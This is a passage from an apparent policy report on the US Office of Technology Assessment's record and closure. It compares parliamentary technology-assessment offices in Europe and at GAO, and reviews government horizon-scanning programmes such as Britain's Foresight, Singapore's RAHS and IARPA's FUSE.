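The most useful independent check on OTA's view of the technology came from GAO, another congressional agency. In February 1992, GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* found that, after nearly a decade and billions of dollars, the programme had repeatedly changed its objectives and design and still faced "tremendous technical challenges". That supports OTA's view. By then, however, the Soviet Union had dissolved, removing the threat of the attack that SDI was planned to stop. The Clinton administration dropped the name in 1993 and turned mainly to defences against shorter-range missiles. The ground-based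 interceptors that the United States began installing in Alaska in 2004 are meant to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. In January 2025, President Trump ordered plans for a new shield that again included interceptors in space.

Missile-defence testing continued to cause trouble. *Political Pressure, Hasty Testing Marred Star Wars Program* describes an independent panel's criticism of officials for accepting short timetables and very few flight tests, which raised the risk of failures and delays. The systems being tested were simpler than the one OTA had studied, so the criticism supports the general worry about testing more than the specific forecast.

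OTA was right, then, to warn Congress against planning on a near-perfect shield. It is harder to give it credit for its forecasts of how a deployed system would perform, because they can be checked only if somebody builds one. The reports may also have affected the outcome. The New Atlantis says that the 1988 report gave Democrats in Congress arguments for scaling the programme back, and OTA had made its dates for the later phases conditional on more money.

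### The closure

Gibbons left in January 1993 to become President Clinton's science adviser. While the Board was choosing his successor, its members told Roger Herdman, the physician who got the job, that money would be tighter and that OTA needed to produce reports faster. Herdman reorganised the programmes and cut the number of managers. In 1993 a handful of conservative members of Congress also tried to end OTA's funding, but made little progress. A year after Gibbons left, Reppert, in *Internal Problems Confront OTA In Wake Of John Gibbons's Move*, described an office in a difficult transition.

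The November 1994 election gave OTA's opponents the votes to close it. Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker of the House, had led the Republican campaign with the Contract with America, a manifesto that included pledges to cut congressional spending. The American Institute of Physics reported in early 1995 that congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion. OTA cost about $22 million. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican on OTA's Board, described the mood as "scorch and burn".

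According to the Congressional Research Service, the House did not formally appoint its members of the Board that year, and the senators served as the board until OTA closed. However, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) lists five representatives on the Board at its last meeting, with Houghton as chair. They may have continued to serve without formal appointment. The Act required the chair in that Congress to come from the House, so the lack of appointments also left the chair's position in doubt.

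Houghton tried to save OTA's work by proposing to transfer most of its money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions and writes briefings for them. Henry Hyde, a conservative Illinois Republican, supported him, telling the House that the plan would cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget from $22 million to $15 million while preserving OTA's function. The Congressional Research Service's history says the amendment did not pass, but it also quotes a Senate committee report saying that the House had adopted an amendment to transfer OTA's functions. The House may have voted on more than one version. The Senate committee opposed a transfer because it thought a merger would harm the research service, and the plan failed.

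Senators from both parties tried to restore OTA's funding but, in Edward Kennedy's words, "came up a few votes short". Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* reports that negotiators from the two chambers settled the matter on 27 July. Congress gave OTA $3.6 million to wind up its affairs, and it closed on 29 September 1995 with more than 30 reports still to deliver.

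The Technology Assessment Act is still in force, so Congress could reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a new Board and advisory council. *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Don Beyer, describes the latest attempt to revive the idea, a proposed Congressional Office of Technology.

### Old complaints: duplication and delay

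In the House, Ron Packard, the California Republican whose subcommittee wrote the bill, argued that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. But he also said that OTA had "done a good job" and that its professionals could do the same work elsewhere. This second argument was that others could take over the work, not that they were already doing it. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, replied that the General Accounting Office employed auditors rather than scientists, that the Congressional Research Service was busy with members' requests, and that both faced cuts of their own.

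Later events mostly support Inouye. Congress turned to the National Academies, the private scientific bodies that advise the government, but its use of them rose only briefly before returning to its earlier level. GAO began technology assessments only in 2002 and had completed 16 by 2019, about as many as OTA used to start in a year. If other agencies had been doing OTA's work, Congress would have had no reason to ask GAO to start doing it. But Congress went seven years without a replacement, which suggests that most members felt no urgent need for one.

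The charge of duplication also does not explain why Congress closed OTA when it did. Kunkle observed in 1995 that members had raised the same objection before OTA existed. Jim Sasser, the Democratic senator who chaired the subcommittee on OTA's budget, repeated it in 1979. The charge gave Congress a respectable reason to close the office, but that reason had been available for more than twenty years.

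Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, wrote in 2001 that OTA's reports too often arrived "well after the decisions had been made". Peter Blair, in his Statecraft interview, accepts that timeliness was a problem. A former colleague of Blair's told The New Atlantis that OTA dealt with slow-building problems rather than immediate threats. That is a fair answer for reports on nuclear waste or ageing, but it does not help a committee that has to vote next month.

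Slowness alone does not explain OTA's closure. The National Academies often took longer than OTA, and sometimes needed two years just to begin a study, yet they survived. The comparison is imperfect, because the Academies do most of their government work for executive agencies and have no line in Congress's own budget. The Congressional Research Service, which worked quickly, did survive, as Walker's explanation would predict, but so did GAO, which had a much larger staff to cut.

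The missile-defence paper shows that publishing on time also carried a risk. It came out in time for a committee's hearing, but because it was a background paper, it had not gone through the panel or a Board vote. Those steps might have protected OTA in the argument that followed.

### Bias, and the memory of missile defence

Gingrich later called OTA a bureaucracy "made up largely of liberal Democrats" that often gave bad advice. He also thought members could talk to scientists themselves. The New Atlantis reports that many leading Republicans shared his suspicion of OTA's politics, and remembered both the missile-defence reports and the earlier quarrel over Kennedy's influence. It adds that they rarely said so in public, which makes this motive difficult to test.

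OTA's budget rose to $15.55 million in the year after Carter's paper, while Republicans controlled the Senate, and peaked in real terms four years after Helms's attack. So Congress did not punish OTA at the time. But Democrats controlled the House throughout those years and could protect OTA, and resentment that had no effect in 1985 could still have mattered once Republicans controlled both chambers.

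The behaviour of individual Republicans is better evidence. Hatch, who had asked for the ethics investigation in 1984, sponsored an amendment to save OTA in 1995. So did Stevens, who had warned of its destruction. Both knew the missile-defence affair in detail and had reasons to be angry about it. Long service on the Board may have made them loyal to the institution or convinced them that the bias was less serious than outsiders believed. Either way, the Republicans who knew most about the dispute did not treat it as grounds for closure. Blair, who worked at OTA during the dispute, also doubts that it was the main cause of the closure, although he naturally rejects the charge of bias.

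OTA's work may have had a milder form of bias. Issues in Science and Technology's *Filling the Policy Vacuum Created by OTA’s Demise* judges that OTA's procedures largely kept individual agendas in check, but that its work favoured federal action over markets and the states. That preference would have bothered the Republican majority of 1995 more than any laser study, and balancing the Board by party would not have removed it.

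### An easy cut with few defenders

Blair thinks Congress closed OTA partly for symbolic reasons. OTA accounted for about 1 per cent of the legislative budget, and closing it let the new majority say it had abolished an entire agency. The Harvard Ash Center (2024) also calls the closure a "largely symbolic cost-savings effort". The $22 million saving was significant, at about a tenth of the $200 million the leadership wanted to cut. But Congress rejected Houghton's plan, which would have saved a third as much and kept most of OTA's work. GAO lost far more people, with its staff falling by 39 per cent between 1992 and 1998, but it stayed open, so those cuts did not let the majority claim to have abolished an agency.

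Symbolism explains why Congress might want to close a small agency. Blair adds that Congress chose OTA because the office had no following among ordinary members. It worked for committee chairs, and in 1995 the other party took over the chairs. By his account, about a third of the members were new and did not know what OTA was. Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists reaches a similar but stronger conclusion, that OTA closed for "lack of demand" because too few members ever used it. She thinks OTA achieved credibility and legitimacy but never salience.

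Demand for OTA's work was high, but it came from a small number of powerful people who could all lose their power in one election. OTA worked for 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year, and in its busiest periods its staff testified more than once a week. Its missile-defence reports were clearly relevant to what Congress was debating. Doing more work for the same committees would not have helped, which matters for anyone designing a new office.

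Gibbons gave another explanation in 2005, when he warned that a revived OTA would not be safe if its studies "repeatedly prove inconvenient to vested political interests". Republicans had complained about OTA's work on industrial policy and Democrats about its work on deregulation, and in 1990 protesters came to its offices over a study of alternative cancer treatments. But neither Blair nor The New Atlantis names an industry or lobby that campaigned for the closure in 1995. Blair finds Gibbons's warning more convincing for today's Congress than for the Congress of 1995.

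*Gingrich Said To Be Pro-Science but Anti-Expertise* (Mika, 2012) quotes the columnist Bruce Bartlett, who accuses Gingrich himself of removing experts who could recognise "a harebrained idea when they saw it". Gingrich's Congress did cut committee staffs and abolish an advisory commission on relations between federal, state and local government. But an ordinary budget cut would have affected the same bodies, and the decline in GAO's staff is measured from 1992, before Gingrich became Speaker.

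The most plausible explanation combines several of these causes. Old complaints and partisan distrust gave members defensible reasons to cut OTA, its narrow support left it vulnerable, and the new majority had committed to visible cuts. But the change of party, the turnover of members and the promise to cut spending all came together in January 1995, so OTA's history cannot show how much each contributed. The vote was also close enough that a small change in any of these factors might have saved the office.

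In 1972, Congress considered letting every member request studies from OTA, but Charles Mosher, the Ohio Republican who helped write the bill, assured the House that OTA would take requests from committees, not from individual members. Taking requests from all 535 members might have broadened OTA's narrow support and given it many more defenders in 1995. But OTA might also have spent its two decades on minor requests and never earned a reputation worth defending.

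## Parliamentary offices that survived, changed or closed

Several other legislatures set up technology offices, and most are still open. They belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network, which has 14 full members and 10 associates, according to EPTA's *Full Members*. The associates include Japan, South Korea, Chile and the United States. Members compare methods and publish joint reports, such as a 2024 report on AI and democracy.

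The offices do similar work under different arrangements. In France, members of parliament write the reports, while the German parliament pays a research institute to write them. Two European offices lost their parliaments' backing in 2012, and comparing them and OTA with the surviving offices may show whether the survivors had something the others lacked.

### The Flemish institute

The Flemish Parliament, the legislature of Belgium's Dutch-speaking region, founded its technology assessment institute by decree in July 2000. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a collection of profiles of the offices, describes a board of eight members of parliament from various parties and eight outside experts, chaired by one of the politicians. The institute had only four to six researchers. They chose topics after consulting the parliament's committees, and their methods included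 interviews with experts, citizens' conventions and plays. After an evaluation in 2008, the institute took the name Institute Society and Technology.

In November 2010 the parliament's Bureau, its managing body, set up a group of politicians to review three institutes attached to the parliament. The Green representative walked out in May 2011, arguing that the group was prejudiced and had concluded too early that institutes should close. That October the Bureau decided to close the technology institute by the end of 2012. It reasoned that a parliament cannot finance research, and that "what can be done better elsewhere should be done there".

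The Bureau still wanted some scientific advice. It suggested a committee of parliamentarians and scientists like the one in Catalonia, which the president of the Catalan parliament chairs, but the parliament dropped the idea within months. In July 2012 the Flemish government moved the institute's research and a significant part of its budget to VITO, a research organisation that mainly develops technology. The closure therefore saved less public money than it seemed to, and it left the parliament without the institute's advice.

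The principle about research is a weak explanation on its own. The parliament had financed this research for eleven years, and the Flemish Peace Institute stayed open after the same review even though it also did research. Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues, in *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, point to party politics. In the 1980s the Flemish government ran a campaign to promote biotechnology, new materials and microelectronics. Socialists and trade unions objected that it ignored the social effects, and the government responded by creating a technology assessment foundation led by unions and employers. Socialists and Greens later initiated the parliamentary institute too. Delvenne and colleagues argue that people in the field play down these party ties and present their work as neutral, which leaves them badly prepared when other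 parties don't see it that way.

The Green walkout fits this account, but the institute closed even though the socialists were in the Flemish governing coalition in 2011. Delvenne and colleagues do not claim to have proved why it closed. Delvenne was also not a detached observer, since he had helped campaign for an institute in Wallonia, Belgium's French-speaking region.

In 1994 a minister proposed that Wallonia's science policy council take on technology assessment. The council completed four studies but gave up in 2002 because neither the Walloon parliament nor the government had ever formally asked it for work. Socialist and Green politicians later tried to found a proper institute. Two ministers then spent about two years disagreeing over whether it should serve Wallonia alone or also French speakers in Brussels, and parliament dissolved in 2014 before its committees could pass the decree.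 Wallonia has since become an associate member of EPTA, which no longer lists Flanders.

### The Danish Board of Technology

Denmark set up its first Board of Technology in 1986 as a temporary body, and parliament made it a permanent, independent institution by law in 1995. Its founders wanted it to inform public debate as well as parliament. It became known abroad for the consensus conference, in which a small group of ordinary citizens questions experts about a technology and then writes its own report.

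In the usual Danish design, the organisers recruited a panel of about 14 people of different ages, occupations and backgrounds who had no professional stake in the subject. The panel met for two weekends to learn about the technology, decide which questions the conference should answer and help choose the experts. The conference lasted three or four days and was open to the public. The experts presented their answers, and the panel cross-examined them before withdrawing to write a document stating what its members could agree on. At the end, the experts could correct factual mistakes but not change the conclusions. The Board then passed the document to politicians and the press.

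This design partly answers Sclove's complaint that OTA hid value judgements in its choice of questions. In OTA's electricity study, for instance, a citizens' panel might well have started with household bills. But 14 people cannot statistically represent a country, and the pressure to agree may conceal differences among them. The panel may also ask questions that no parliamentary committee needs answered. Other offices, including the Flemish institute, adopted the method despite these limitations.

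In 2012 Denmark repealed the act that established the Board, and the Board became a private non-profit foundation. It had to rely on contracts with municipalities, government agencies, the European Commission and others, and expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million) that year. In its October 2012 entry for EPTA's comparative table, the Board blamed "block politics", a sharp division between left and right over the previous ten years. It argued that parties talked less across the divide and so had less use for independent assessments. Requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen remarkably in five years.

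That claim is specific, but the Board gave no figures to support it and had an interest in blaming the political climate. A fall in requests could equally mean that members had found its hearings less useful. Delvenne and colleagues cite another explanation from the Danish scholar Maja Horst, who argued that Danes came to take debate about science for granted once an official body existed to organise it. Many Danes had never heard of the Board, despite its fame abroad. Neither explanation depends on a hostile right-wing government, and a centre-left government led by the Social Democrats was in office when the act lapsed. This counts against any simple rule that left-wing parties protect technology assessment.

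The organisation itself did well. In 2023 it took over DeltagerDanmark, which ran public participation projects with municipalities, and the Danish Board of Technology's *Merger of organisations* put the combined staff at 65. It renamed itself Democracy X in 2024. EPTA's *Denmark* notes that Democracy X's projects often involve Danish parliamentarians, though the organisation has been only an associate member of the network since 2017. An organisation can outlive its official role, but for a legislature that wants advice it can count on, the loss of that role matters more than the foundation's growth.

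### The British, German, French and Dutch offices

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) most resembles the Flemish institute. It works inside parliament under a board of ten members of the House of Commons, four members of the House of Lords and four outside scientists and engineers. According to EPTA's comparative table, whose entries date mostly from the 2010s, POST had a director, six specialists and two assistants, with direct running costs of about £500,000 a year. Parliament paid separately for POST's offices and computing. POST also usually had five or six fellows at a time, and outside sponsors helped increase their number.

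POST has tried to be useful to ordinary members, which OTA rarely did. For a briefing on anaerobic digestion, which turns organic waste into gas, it identified the constituencies of more than 60 plants and sent the briefing to their members. This takes little effort and gives a politician with no interest in energy policy a reason to read it. POST's recent subjects include digital sovereignty and the effects of screens and AI on children and young people.

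The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs the German office, TAB, under a contract with the Bundestag. The institute appoints the director after consulting the parliamentary committee for research and technology assessment, but cannot instruct TAB on the content of its work for parliament. The committee decides which studies TAB does and approves the final reports. A group with one member from each party prepares these decisions. TAB had eight scientists when EPTA described it. It has kept working on AI since its 2023 paper on ChatGPT, with a new project on the potential and risks of AI agents and a brief on biological research, security and the spread of bioweapons.

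France's office, OPECST, gives politicians the most work. It has 18 members from the National Assembly and 18 from the Senate, in proportion to party strength, and the two chambers take turns to chair it. For each study, one or more members serve as rapporteurs, who hear the experts and take responsibility for the report. A council of 24 scientists advises them. The three rapporteurs for OPECST's 2024 report on AI after ChatGPT came from the far-right National Rally, the conservative Republicans and the Socialists.

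French reports have politicians who will defend them in a debate, whereas OTA reports often had only an analyst. But readers may see the French reports as political bargains. Politicians can question engineers about an AI model's abilities, but they probably can't check a disputed test result themselves.

The Dutch Rathenau Instituut is further from parliament than any of these offices. It belongs administratively to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences and gets most of its money from the education ministry. None of the eight members of its board in 2025 sat in parliament. Rathenau Instituut's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) reports an income of €7.1 million, up from €5.5 million in 2021. The ministry provided €6.0 million of the 2025 income, and the institute spent slightly more than it received that year.

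Outside clients paid another €1.1 million. The institute tries to keep such work below 20 per cent of its basic grant, and in 2025 it reached 18 per cent. Before accepting a project, the institute checks that the work fits its official tasks and that it can publish the results. An AI monitor that took money or computing power from companies could copy these safeguards, which are more developed than a general promise of independence.

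Parliament is still an important user of Rathenau's research. In September 2025 the presidium of the Dutch lower house backed a committee's request for a study of whether recommendation algorithms could influence elections. After the October election, Rathenau's researchers reported that without internal data from platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, outsiders could hardly establish whether anyone had coordinated interference. They told members that parliament could ask the companies to publish their own post-election reviews. Rathenau was well funded and working at parliament's request, but it still depended on companies for the evidence it most needed.

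### Technology assessment at the GAO

In the United States, technology assessment returned to Congress through its auditor, GAO. GAO carried out a pilot assessment in 2002 on using biometrics, such as fingerprints, at the border. Congress later told it to establish a permanent technology assessment function, and by January 2012 its science and engineering centre had 40 technical staff and had completed seven assessments. In EPTA's comparative table, GAO said it expected to produce no more than two assessments a year because of demand and staffing.

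GAO's work in this area grew after January 2019, when it created a team for science, technology assessment and analytics. Later that year the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises governments, found gaps in four of six kinds of scientific support for Congress. It considered a new agency, but recommended strengthening existing ones and adding an advisory office. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) states that GAO has since substantially closed the gaps, though this is its assessment of its own work. The team had 49 staff in 2019 and expected 175 in 2025, close to the roughly 200 people OTA had when it shut, although GAO's team also audits federal science programmes.

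GAO's team publishes fewer full assessments than OTA did, 32 between 2019 and February 2025, or about five a year. It also offers quicker help, and in 2024 it gave more than 90 consultations to over a dozen committees and more than 20 individual members or their staff. During 2023 and 2024, GAO's experts commented on 17 pieces of draft legislation as requests about AI bills increased. In one case they advised a committee's staff on several AI bills for six months, sometimes answering within 24 hours. Senior officials now also act as "ambassadors" to members who hold no leading committee post, a group in which OTA had few supporters.

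*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), testimony by GAO's acting head, lists 44 assessments that GAO finished or began between 2019 and April 2026. Eight have AI in their titles. They cover uses of AI such as drug development and medical diagnosis, as well as generative AI's training data, commercial development, and environmental and human effects. The newest, *AI and Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2026), warns that attackers are using AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. Its examples include a malware laboratory, discovered in June 2026, where agents tested malicious code against security products. GAO took these examples from industry reporting rather than from its own observations.

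GAO can also influence policy through its audits. In October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* recommended that the Pentagon's AI office define who was responsible for what in its forum on responsible AI, and address staff shortages. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations. An assessment that sets out policy options contains no comparable request for action.

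GAO's annual appropriation rose from $590 million in 2019 to $812 million in 2024, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Cutting Congress's Watchdog Would Be a Costly Mistake*. It then stopped growing. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 to give GAO $415.4 million for 2026, as reported in Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Wrap Up* (2025). David Valadao, the California Republican in charge of the bill, told colleagues that Congress should "lead by example", according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). Republicans made much the same argument in 1995 for cutting Congress's own budget.

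Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that the cut would force the agency to dismiss at least 2,200 people, 63 per cent of its staff, and reverse the build-up of scientific expertise Congress had asked for, MeriTalk reported. GAO spends most of its money on staff, so halving its budget could hardly have avoided job losses, though Dodaro had reason to describe the worst outcome. Democrats on the committee led the objections, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget, Democrats Cry Foul*. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, also defended the agency because its audits save money. In the end Congress kept the appropriation at $812 million.

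In May 2026 the House committee proposed another cut to GAO's budget, of 25 per cent. Senate Republicans responded in November with a draft bill that would give GAO the $860 million it had requested (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). Temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and GAO has had no permanent head since Dodaro retired in 2025. Even the full request would pay for 3,210 staff, about 10 per cent fewer than at the end of the 2024 budget year.

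GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the House bill would have barred GAO from suing over money the president withholds unless Congress authorised the case. This dispute has little to do with technology. A science team inside a large audit agency has more defenders than OTA had, but it is also exposed to disputes over work it had no part in.

### Patterns and exceptions

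| Office | Host | Who governs it | Size or money | Main method | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish institute (2000) | Flemish Parliament | 8 politicians, 8 experts | 4–6 researchers | Expert and public participation | Closed 2012; research moved to VITO |
| Danish Board (1986) | Independent public body | Own board | €1.2 million expected as a foundation in 2012 | Consensus conferences and other participation | Lost its founding act in 2012; now a private foundation |
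| POST (1989) | UK Parliament | 14 politicians, 4 outsiders | £0.5 million in direct costs (2010s) | Short briefings | Open |
| TAB (1990) | Research institute under contract | Parliamentary committee | 8 scientists (2010s) | Expert studies | Open |
| OPECST (1983) | French Parliament | 36 politicians | Members write reports; 24 scientific advisers | Hearings led by rapporteurs | Open |
| Rathenau (1986) | Royal academy | Board with no sitting politicians | €7.1 million (2025) | Research and public dialogue | Open and growing |
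| GAO science team (2019; pilot 2002) | Congress's audit agency | Head of GAO | 175 staff projected for 2025 | Assessments, briefings, consultations | Open; host's budget under threat |

A strong host institution seems to protect an office, but it does not fully explain which offices survived. TAB, Rathenau and GAO's team all belong to larger institutions with other work and other supporters, so a new majority cannot abolish them as visibly as Congress abolished OTA. But POST has lasted inside parliament, even though its staff is about as small as that of the Flemish institute, which closed, and its board has a similar mix of politicians and experts. Independence from parliament does not explain survival either, since the Danish Board was more independent than POST or the Flemish institute but was not the safest of the three.

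An office that expects changes of government probably needs support from several parties, but a balanced board does not guarantee that support. OTA had an exactly balanced Board and the Flemish institute had politicians from various parties, yet both closed, while Rathenau has survived for forty years and now has no politicians on its board. Politicians' role in the office may matter more than how many seats each party has. TAB's committee approves its reports, and OPECST's members are responsible for theirs. In Finland, 17 members of parliament run the Committee for the Future, which decides on its own small research budget and which parliament made permanent in 2000. Members have a personal reason to keep a body that gives them a role and public credit. But OTA's Board also chose studies and voted on reports, so formal control was not enough to save it.

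Low cost has protected offices even less reliably. A small budget makes an office easier to afford, but it also means that few people notice if the office closes. The Flemish institute closed although it was one of the smallest offices, while Rathenau, one of the larger European ones, has grown. Norway kept its Board of Technology and Denmark did not keep its own, although the two neighbouring countries have similar political systems and both boards involved lay people in their work. The Norwegian board had about €1.1 million a year when EPTA described it, close to what the Danish foundation expected to earn in 2012.

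The evidence on whether having a wide range of users helps an office survive is also mixed. OTA's dependence on committee chairs was a serious weakness, yet TAB has lasted more than three decades while working mainly for one parliament through one committee. The Danish Board served parliament, local government and the public, and still lost its official status, but its many clients gave it an income after the state withdrew. An office inside a legislature probably benefits from having many users only if some of them sit on the bodies that decide its budget. GAO's ambassadors and POST's constituency briefings are therefore sensible, though neither has yet been shown to change a budget vote.

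A founding law has not protected offices much either. The Danish Board had its own act and the Flemish institute had a decree. Congress closed OTA without repealing its act, while TAB continues under a contract. A law can define an office's powers and make it harder for a single minister to interfere, but a parliamentary majority can repeal the law or stop funding the office.

These comparisons can rule out simple explanations more easily than they can establish a better one. The table has only seven offices, while five yes-or-no features, such as an outside host or a low budget, can combine in 32 ways. The offices also work under different constitutions. Britain usually has single-party governments, Denmark, Flanders and the Netherlands have coalitions, and the US Congress controls its own budget separately from the president. These differences don't neatly separate the offices that closed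 from those that survived, because both European closures and several of the survivors were in coalition systems.

An office may also have survived because nobody with enough votes tried to close it. Even OTA would have looked durable in 1993. GAO faced a serious test in 2025 and kept its funding, but its science team has existed in its present form for only seven years.

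## Government horizon-scanning programmes and how they fared

Government horizon scanners have to find their own subjects, whereas parliamentary technology offices mostly study subjects that legislators have picked. The scanners report to ministers, officials or intelligence analysts and publish only part of their work, but several programmes have left enough on record to show how a scan works and why officials often did little with the results.

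### How a scan works

In 2009, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality began funding a horizon scan to find new drugs, devices and treatments that might meet unmet needs. *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016) describes each stage of the scan.

Medical librarians searched journals, company press releases, trade publications and newsletters every day for leads. They kept the leads that met set criteria, such as falling within the agency's priority areas, and grouped them by subject. Grouping matters because a cluster of trials, patents and company announcements about a new implant may be far more significant than a single press release.

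Analysts then nominated topics, and a larger group that included librarians, managers and invited experts voted on them. (Other scanners, including those who use the British template, score topics at this stage.) Each topic that won a majority went to an analyst who knew the field and to a librarian who compiled a profile. Experts inside and outside the programme reviewed the profiles. The team then reported on the topics likely to have the most impact and updated its reports every six months.

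Staff followed topics from a year before regulatory approval until two years after it. Scanners need the follow-up after approval to learn which of their warnings were worth giving.

The programme's weak point was that its audience did not have to use the scan. The agency had meant it to help decide which medical research to fund, but in 2010 Congress created a separate institute to fund that research, and the institute set its own priorities.

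### Britain's Foresight and horizon-scanning units

The British government started its Foresight programme in 1994 to help set priorities for research. Later projects brought experts together to study a single subject, such as flooding or obesity, for a year or more. In 2005 the government added a Horizon Scanning Centre to search more widely. The centre's Delta Scan collected expert views on coming developments in science and technology. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) examined Delta Scan as one of three pioneering systems.

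Departments also did their own scanning. Jon Day, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, reviewed all this work and recommended better coordination from the centre. In July 2013 the government launched a new programme run from the Cabinet Office.

Ten months later the House of Commons science committee found "substantial weaknesses" in the programme. The committee criticised its lack of transparency and its failure to bring in outside views, and blamed both on poor planning and unclear ministerial oversight (UK Parliament, *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views*, 2014). Andrew Miller, the committee's chair, complained that the new bodies "consist entirely of civil servants" (Chambers, *Select committee attacks ‘flawed’ horizon-scanning programme*, 2014). The committee also criticised the separation between the Cabinet Office team and the older Foresight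 unit in the Government Office for Science. According to Science Policy UK's *Inquiry on Government Horizon Scanning*, officials defined terms such as "horizon scanning" and "visioning" loosely and sometimes used them interchangeably.

In its July 2014 reply to the committee, *Horizon Scanning*, the government called the programme relatively new and said it was keen to work better with outside experts. The committee had judged the programme's organisation, and ten months was too short to judge its warnings. But a group made up only of officials is likely to share the assumptions of the departments it is meant to alert, and the public inquiry into Covid-19 later found a similar problem in British emergency planning.

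Governments have reorganised the units responsible for foresight several times, but the work has continued. The Government Office for Science was still publishing guidance on foresight in 2025, more than thirty years after the first Foresight programme.

### Singapore's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme

Singapore's government had used scenario planning for years before it began horizon scanning. In 2001 it uncovered a terrorist plot, and in 2003 the country suffered an outbreak of SARS, a new respiratory disease. A security review in 2004 led to the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme (RAHS), based in the Prime Minister's Office. Tony Tan, then deputy prime minister, told parliament that the programme would help the country "anticipate and deal with shocks to our system" (quoted in RSIS 2020, a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies).

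The Glass Room's *The Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS)* reports that Singapore developed RAHS in consultation with John Poindexter, a former US national security adviser. Poindexter had designed Total Information Awareness, a plan to search large databases for signs of terrorism. Congress stopped funding the plan in 2003 after protests about privacy.

Singapore's RAHS programme gave analysts software for the early stages of a scan. Singapore Management University's *SMU & National Security Coordination Secretariat partner on pilot RAHS Outreach Initiative* (2007) describes a tool for detecting weak signals of crises and turning points, and reports that the government also let students try it. Ng's (2013) slides on Singapore's risk management present RAHS as a platform that agencies shared, partly to cope with too much information and to counter analysts' biases. *Integrating Foresight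 into Policy*, Brockmann's (2013) interview with the programme's director, reports that the government reorganised the programme in January 2012 into a Think Centre, a Solutions Centre and an Experimentation Centre.

Ng reports that Singapore's government also built scenario planning into its annual planning and budget cycles. Agencies therefore see the scenarios when they draw up their plans. In Britain and the United States, scanning teams usually have to persuade departments to read their reports. Singapore also has a separate Centre for Strategic Futures, which does longer-term research and coordinates foresight across government.

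Outsiders can hardly judge how well RAHS works, because its main users are security officials. *About NSCS* still lists anticipating new security risks among the tasks of RAHS's parent body, the National Security Coordination Secretariat. But one party has governed Singapore since 1959, so RAHS has never been through a change of government, and other countries can learn little from its long life about how to make such a programme last.

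### FUSE and the attempt to automate scanning

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched the Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition programme (FUSE) in 2011. IARPA wanted software to do most of the work of horizon scanning. The programme's central hypothesis was that new technical fields leave traces in public papers and patents before most people notice those fields.

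Murdick (2010) set out the plan for potential bidders in *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*. The software would read the full text of millions of documents and label details such as methods, results, organisations and funding sources. It would combine these details across related documents and look for changes over time, such as a sudden acceleration or a plateau. Statistical models would score each field on whether it contained a new capability, whether that capability was maturing and whether anyone was applying it. The highest-scoring fields would go to the top of an analyst's queue with the supporting evidence.

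Murdick used the example of DNA microarrays, chips that measure the activity of many genes at once. Two researchers filed a patent application in June 1989, a paper followed in *Science* in February 1991, and academics began to explore applications in 1993. Affymetrix released its GeneChip in 1994, and publications then multiplied. To give useful warning, a horizon scanner would have had to identify the field from a handful of documents in the early 1990s.

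IARPA planned to test the software on historical cases, including fields that had not taken off. In the middle phase, experts were to judge that more than 60 per cent of the top-ranked fields were worth reviewing, rising later to more than 80 per cent. The target fell to 70 per cent for the last and hardest phase, which covered capabilities that emerge when several fields combine. The software also had to process a month of new publications within 24 hours. These targets were unusually precise for a scanning programme, but the percentages measured whether experts thought a field was worth reviewing, which is easier to achieve than predicting its future correctly.

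The programme's aims narrowed over time. In an early description, *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program*, IARPA promised to identify groups of documents that represented emerging fields, in English and at least two other languages. In a later one, *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, it promised to identify technical terms, in English and Chinese. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues report that by 2016 FUSE was predicting which terms of one to four words would become more common over the next two or three years. Researchers can easily check such a forecast, but analysts still have to work out whether the technology behind the term matters.

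Columbia University, Raytheon BBN Technologies and SRI International led the later teams. According to a headline IARPA linked to, one BBN contract was worth $1.7 million, so the whole programme must have cost considerably more.

IARPA also paid for research into whether anyone would use such tools. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues interviewed staff at eleven federal agencies and offices, including the CIA, the Air Force's research office and GAO. The interviewees distrusted automated tools, and staff at one Pentagon office said that in their experience people trust people, not tools. An official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, IARPA's parent organisation, could not see where automated forecasting would enter the decision-making chain. The interviewers came across no cases in which a decision-maker worked closely with a forecasting tool, as there was always at least one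 analyst, and sometimes several layers of staff, between them.

The interviewees mostly wanted help understanding what already existed. They had more to read than they could manage, and some technologies changed faster than they could follow. Many agencies responsible for emerging technologies had therefore ended up concentrating on current ones. The interviewees described a need that capability monitoring would meet better than forecasting, although their eleven agencies were chosen for variety and are not a representative sample.

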